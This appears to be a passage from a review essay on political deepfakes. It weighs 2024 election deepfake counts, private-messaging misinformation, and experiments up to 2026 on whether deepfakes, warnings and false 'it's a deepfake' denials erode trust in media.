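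### Counting the fakes of 2024

A count of deepfakes from the same elections also supported the skeptics. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) analysed every case in WIRED magazine's worldwide database. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Many of these were campaign materials, such as a speech translated into a language the candidate doesn't speak. Four of the other 39 were financial scams, leaving 35 deceptive political cases. For each deceptive case, they estimated that someone could have made similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most.

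The fake Biden call appears in both arguments. A magician made it in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that a voice impersonator could have recorded the same message, and that nobody knows whether it kept any voters at home. AI made the recording cheaper, but the political consultant behind the call still had to reach voters by telephone and faced a $6 million fine.

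Kapoor and Narayanan also reported that cheap fakes, meaning false or misleading media made without AI, were seven times as common as AI content in one collection of misinformation about the American election. Anstead and Cammaerts studied only images and video, collecting 402 pieces of misinformation from the feeds of dummy accounts that followed prominent left-wing or right-wing users. AI content made up more than half of their American sample, but a minority in Belgium, France and the UK. They also counted satire, which accounted for just over half of the British items. Estimates of how common AI fakes are therefore depend heavily on where researchers look and what they count.

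The database also covers some of the cases that worried Jennings and Chadwick better than others. A single robocall is easy to list as an incident, but a network of websites that rewrites news articles by machine is harder to count, and its individual articles may never attract attention. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that the database might be missing many entries. They also called the liar's dividend a real danger but left it out of their analysis, so their count is evidence about deceptive content, not about denial or distrust.

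Even a genuine recording can look like a deepfake. In May 2024, a video of the Labour MP Rachael Maskell calling for continued mass migration spread among right-wing users. Her lips did not seem to match her words, but the news site Verdict explained that the video was real. It came from a 2015 rally, and people were sharing it as if it were new.

Researchers also disagree about why deceptive deepfakes were so rare. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) disputes explanations based on quality, cost and distribution, including those of Simon and colleagues and Kapoor and Narayanan. It reports that political consultants, influencers and other creators tend to use AI openly or to promote their own side, because hidden or derogatory fakes could bring legal trouble or damage their reputations. If so, deepfakes were rare in 2024 because creators held back as well as because demand was weak, and they could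 become more common if creators had less to fear. This view is closer to that of Jennings and Chadwick, who argued that regulation and public pressure had already changed how people used the technology.

### Misinformation in private messages

Most of Chadwick's recent research on misinformation concerns messages between people who know each other. He and his colleagues, including Vaccari, ran a project on how people share misinformation in everyday life, especially on personal messaging services such as WhatsApp. They studied whether people let false claims pass to avoid conflict, and whether a group could limit misinformation by agreeing on its own rules. They also examined the labels that WhatsApp attaches to some messages. The Government Office for Science roundtable drew on that work when it noted that users understand such labels poorly.

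This research covers private messaging, where the skeptics have less evidence. Brennen and colleagues cautioned that fact-checkers probably miss much of what circulates in messaging apps because they cannot easily see it. The argument from demand is also weaker there. A person who never looks for misinformation may still receive it from a relative in a family chat, and may find it harder to dismiss than a stranger's post. Public data cannot settle whether deepfakes are common in private chats.

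Chadwick's publication list contains no deepfake experiment after the one from 2020 and, apart from the roundtable notes, nothing from 2025 specifically about deepfakes. His 2025 papers include a study with Vaccari and others on what happens when people attribute a false message to a source that did not produce it, a form of deception that does not require AI.

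## Later experiments, up to 2026, on whether deepfakes spread distrust

Chadwick ran no second deepfake experiment. Other researchers tested the 2020 finding that a deceptive deepfake leaves more viewers uncertain without convincing more of them, but they did not repeat the 2020 design. Some measured trust in media more broadly, and others studied warnings, false denials or newer fakes, so their results bear on different parts of the 2020 argument.

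Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou (2024), in *After Deception*, came closest to measuring generalized distrust. They presented news to 951 people in Germany as audio, ordinary video or 360-degree video. Some participants received a deepfake, while a control group received authentic material. The researchers measured how credible people found media before and after revealing the fakes. Perceived credibility fell after the reveal in all three formats, but not in the control group.

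This is better evidence of generalized distrust than the 2020 experiment, because it includes people who saw no deepfake and measures trust in more than news on social media. It also makes the flat trust averages from 2020 harder to interpret. If revealing a deepfake lowers trust in other media, as it did in Germany, the educational video used in 2020 may also have lowered trust and hidden any harm from the deceptive clips. Even if learning that Jordan Peele voiced the synthetic Obama makes viewers surer about that video, it can make them less sure about the next one they see.

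Weikmann and colleagues also asked people how well they thought they could tell real media from fake. This confidence fell even among those who had seen only authentic news. Perhaps just taking part in a study about fakes lowered it.

### Warnings and genuine videos

People may also doubt recordings because they have heard about deepfakes. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested this in two online experiments in 2020. Some participants saw a video under a warning that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said. All participants later rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake.

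In the first experiment, 1,396 participants watched an actor playing a politician who wanted to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a version with a swapped face. In the second, 1,925 participants, all of whom knew that Mitt Romney was a Republican, watched genuine footage from 2002 of him promising to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion, an unusual position in his party.

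| Video | Warning | Agreed it was a deepfake | Neither | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of the actor | No | 24.2% | 32.1% | 43.7% |
| Deepfake of the actor | Yes | 35.4% | 38.9% | 25.7% |
| Genuine Romney video | No | 24.2% | 45.9% | 29.9% |
| Genuine Romney video | Yes | 34.6% | 40.6% | 24.8% |

The warning made people more suspicious of both the deepfake and the genuine videos. On the seven-point scale, suspicion rose by 0.5 points for the deepfake of the actor, 0.73 for the real recording of him and 0.26 for the real video of Romney. The warning did not help people tell the actor's two videos apart. It also made them less likely to say Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion; the share who did fell by 14.1 percentage points.

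In the Romney experiment, fewer people chose the middle answer after the warning and more reached the wrong conclusion. That is arguably worse than the "don't know" answers of 2020, since an unsure person can still wait for better evidence. However, the warning appeared directly above the clip, so viewers might reasonably have taken it as a hint about that clip. Ternovski and colleagues cautioned against assuming that every kind of information about deepfakes has this effect, and did not test how long the suspicion lasts.

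*Echoes of Doubt* (2025) reports a similar result with newer AI tools and news items. Its 897 Canadian participants watched explainer videos on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation or art. The videos made people more likely to call online news false, but no better at telling false news from true.

Other ways of informing people may work better. In an article in The Conway Daily Sun, a researcher reported that written information and interactive games both helped people spot political deepfakes. Better detection is good for trust only if people do not also reject more genuine clips, since a person could catch every fake by calling everything fake. Labels raise the same concern on a smaller scale. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested labels on policy articles and found limited effects beyond the labelled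 item.

### The skeptics' reply and a test of it

Simon and Altay addressed the distrust argument in July 2025, in a part of their paper called "Destabilization of reality". They accepted that people may become more skeptical, especially of unfamiliar sources, but wrote that this "has not been properly empirically documented yet". They did not cite the 2020 experiment on this point, only the German one, and objected that its participants had seen a single short deepfake under tightly controlled conditions. They also objected that the fall in credibility might be a passing reaction to something new.

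The objection is fair, and it also applies to the 2020 experiment. But Ternovski and colleagues had already reported disbelief in genuine videos three years earlier. Whether their evidence is adequate depends on how much weight one gives to a warning placed above a clip in an online survey.

The skeptics mainly argued that people judge a video by who is showing it to them as well as by how real it looks, so they may find weak footage from a trusted source more convincing than perfect footage from a dubious one. Simon and Altay therefore thought that people might become more selective and rely more on outlets they consider authoritative, instead of doubting everything. Established news providers "might not see much of an effect at all". Photoshop had caused similar worries, but people largely went on trusting pictures.

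A field experiment with the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung tested both halves of this prediction. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) report that 17,199 people, nearly all of them subscribers, took one of two randomly assigned quizzes in February and March 2025. One quiz showed three pairs of pictures and asked which pictures AI had generated. People got only 28 percent of the answers right. The other quiz showed real pictures and asked in which countries they were taken, and people got 88 percent right.

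The AI quiz made people much more concerned about misinformation, by 0.31 standard deviations. It also lowered their trust in every outlet and platform on the list:

| Outlet or platform | Average trust after the other quiz (0 to 3) | Change with the AI quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Süddeutsche Zeitung | 2.91 | −0.019 |
| ARD and ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.80 | −0.023 |
| Bild (tabloid) | 0.82 | −0.049 |
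| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.047 |
| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.020 |
| X | 0.25 | −0.031 |

This is generalized distrust in the strict sense, since trust fell even in the newspaper that the readers were paying for. But the falls are tiny. The fall for Instagram is equivalent to 47 people in 1,000 moving down one step on the scale, and the fall for Süddeutsche Zeitung to 19 in 1,000. These are not much larger than the indirect effect in the 2020 experiment, which was 0.015 on a scale of the same length. The German experiment detected such small changes because it had more than eight times as many participants. Unlike the 2020 experiment, it varied how aware people were that AI pictures are hard to recognise.

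Meanwhile, daily visits to the newspaper by readers who had taken the AI quiz rose by 2.5 percent relative to the other group in the first three days, although the gain faded over the following weeks. Five months later, the share who still subscribed was about one percentage point higher among the AI quiz group, which means that roughly a third fewer had cancelled. Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which a reliable outlet becomes more valuable as the alternatives get worse, even if people trust it slightly less than before. Simon and Altay were therefore right about where these readers would turn, and nearly right about trust, since trust in established outlets fell only slightly.

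Subscribers to a respected newspaper are the people most likely to react this way. People who trust no outlet have none to turn to, and the experiment provides little evidence about them. One of the researchers also works for Süddeutsche Zeitung, which has a commercial interest in the result. In February 2026, a follow-up survey of 1,683 people found no detectable effect on trust or on concern about misinformation. This fits the skeptics' suspicion that such effects pass quickly, but the survey was too small to rule out that the original drop in trust in social media had persisted in full.

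A larger trial ran at a German news outlet in September 2025, using a mailing list of about 150,000 subscribers. According to its registration, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption*, it tests whether information about deepfakes makes people read more and keep their subscriptions.

### False claims that a real video is a deepfake

Schiff and colleagues had found that false denials rarely helped a politician when the evidence was a video. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) called that conclusion premature, partly because many of the earlier participants already knew the clips. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine video of one of two American state politicians slurring words during a speech. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either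 apologised or falsely called the video a deepfake.

The politicians were rated much higher after the false claim than after the apology, scoring 4.39 and 4.07 compared with 2.97 and 3.01 on a seven-point scale of leadership ability. Participants who read the false claim were also more inclined to think that someone had manipulated the video. Part of the gap in ratings may come from harm done by the apology, which confirms that the politician did something wrong. Schiff and colleagues compared denials of video with silence, which is a harder test of whether lying helps.

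The results for trust resemble those of 2020. The false claim raised doubt about the video, and people with more doubt trusted the media less (a correlation of −0.20), but average trust in the media did not differ significantly between the groups. The link between doubt and distrust is again only a correlation, this time without an adjustment for earlier trust. People who already distrust journalists may be more likely to believe that a news video is fake. With 182 participants, Grohmann and colleagues could also have missed a small fall in average trust.

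Outside the laboratory, a false claim that a real recording is a deepfake can convince very few people. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that AI had produced a leaked recording of him, but the recording was authentic. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, classified 105 of the most-liked comments under Ardol's statement on X and found that 91.4 percent expressed distrust of it and 1.9 percent expressed belief. By comparison, 9.4 percent of 106 comments expressed trust in a post that shared a fake recording of Sudan's army chief.

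The reasons commenters gave support the skeptics' point about sources. Among the reasons for distrusting the post with the fake recording, 37 percent concerned the person who posted it and only 10.3 percent concerned the use of AI. The most common reason for rejecting Ardol's excuse, at 35.2 percent, was that AI could not have produced the recording. Commenters pointed to its inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices. That was a reasonable argument in 2023, but it becomes less reliable as the technology improves. Comments are also weak evidence of what people believe, as Mohamed warns, and people who reply to a politician are not typical of the public.

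### Whether video deceives more than text

The 2020 study's other finding, on deception, has often been used as evidence that deepfakes are weak. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, by Barari, Lucas and Munger, first circulated in January 2021 and made a more useful comparison, presenting invented political scandals as deepfake video, audio or text. It sampled 5,750 Americans, according to *Deepfakes Fool Voters — But Not More Than Headlines or Audio*. The deepfakes convinced over 40 percent of people that the scandals had happened, but were no more convincing than text or audio, according to *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, published by WashU, Lucas's university.

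This supports the skeptics' view that AI video has no special power to deceive, but not their view that people resist deepfakes. In 2020, only 15 to 17 percent of viewers believed that Obama had insulted Trump. The questions differed, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that the 2020 figure was low largely because Vaccari and Chadwick had chosen an absurd line, and that a more plausible scandal can deceive far more people.

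Fake videos may also do more damage than fake text even when people believe them to a similar degree. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) tested fakes about sex, corruption and prejudice on 2,085 people. The videos substantially harmed politicians' reputations, while text-only fakes did not, and journalists' fact-checks reduced the harm. This conflicts with Barari and colleagues, who found that fake video turned people against a politician about as much as other fake news did.

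PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in the United States and the Netherlands in which politicians lost standing even among viewers who realised the video was fake. The 2020 question about Obama would not measure that kind of harm.

### What newer video generators change

Most of these experiments used fakes that are now old. The BuzzFeed video took 56 hours to render and needed an impressionist. By 2025, Google's Veo 3 could generate a scene from a written description, with background sound and lip-synced speech. For *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026), researchers used Veo 3's successor, Veo 3.1, to recreate real videos from a description and the first frame. Jennings and Chadwick had remarked in December 2024 that deepfake video was still hard to make, but that was out of date within a year.

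Viewers now have trouble recognising such clips. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, asked 87 people to judge 36 silent clips, half of them real. People recognised the Veo 3 clips as AI-generated only 43 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing, compared with 79 percent for clips that another model had animated from a still image. They also mistook 36 percent of the real clips for AI.

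Participants in a study by Sarfraz and colleagues called about 57 percent of the AI clips and 36 percent of the real ones AI-generated. Overall, they judged roughly 46 percent of the clips to be AI-generated, when the true share was half. These averages do not support the researchers' conclusion that people tend to assume a video is synthetic, which would be a sign of spreading distrust. Real scenes of nature were an exception, as people judged slightly more than half of them to be fake.

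A larger experiment also found no general suspicion. In November 2025, Xue, Qian and colleagues showed 973 American adults everyday scenes, half of them generated with Veo 3, Midjourney or OpenAI's Sora 2 (*Sure Enough to Share?*, 2026). Participants judged 62.5 percent correctly and showed almost no bias towards answering "real" or "fake". Their confidence averaged 64 percent, so as a group it was close to their accuracy. Those who were overconfident in their individual judgments were more likely to judge clips real and to say they would share them.

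Xue and colleagues saw far fewer "AI" answers than would be expected if people had learned to treat every video as fake. But participants knew that some clips were AI-generated and had to choose between two answers, so the experiment cannot show how often people doubt videos in daily life. The clips in both experiments were also silent, and neither experiment tested a false statement by a known politician.

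Improvements in deepfakes cast more doubt on the 2020 result about deception than on the other 2020 results. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) found that visible and audible flaws in a deepfake make its message less credible. Their experiment, run in 2023 with 365 Americans, used an educational video about viruses, made with tools that are now dated. The Obama clip probably had similar flaws. A version without them might persuade some of the people who answered "I don't know" in 2020, which would increase deception and reduce uncertainty. But uncertainty could rise if people know that flawless fakes exist and stop relying on what they see.

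Cheaper video also removes one of the obstacles that Jennings and Chadwick think kept deepfake videos out of the 2024 elections. During the 2026 American midterm campaign, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee released a deepfake of the Democratic candidate James Talarico reading his old social media posts aloud. The video carried a tiny "AI Generated" label that many voters might miss, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026). In Britain, *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) describes a series of nearly identical fakes in which Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announces measures such as a tax on Christmas decorations or a ban on carrying hot drinks in public.

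This change weakens the skeptics' argument that demand limits the spread of misinformation less, because that argument never depended on fakes being hard to make. The Starmer fakes seem to fit the argument, since they targeted people who already distrusted the government. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* could not assess whether the fakes changed anyone's attitudes.
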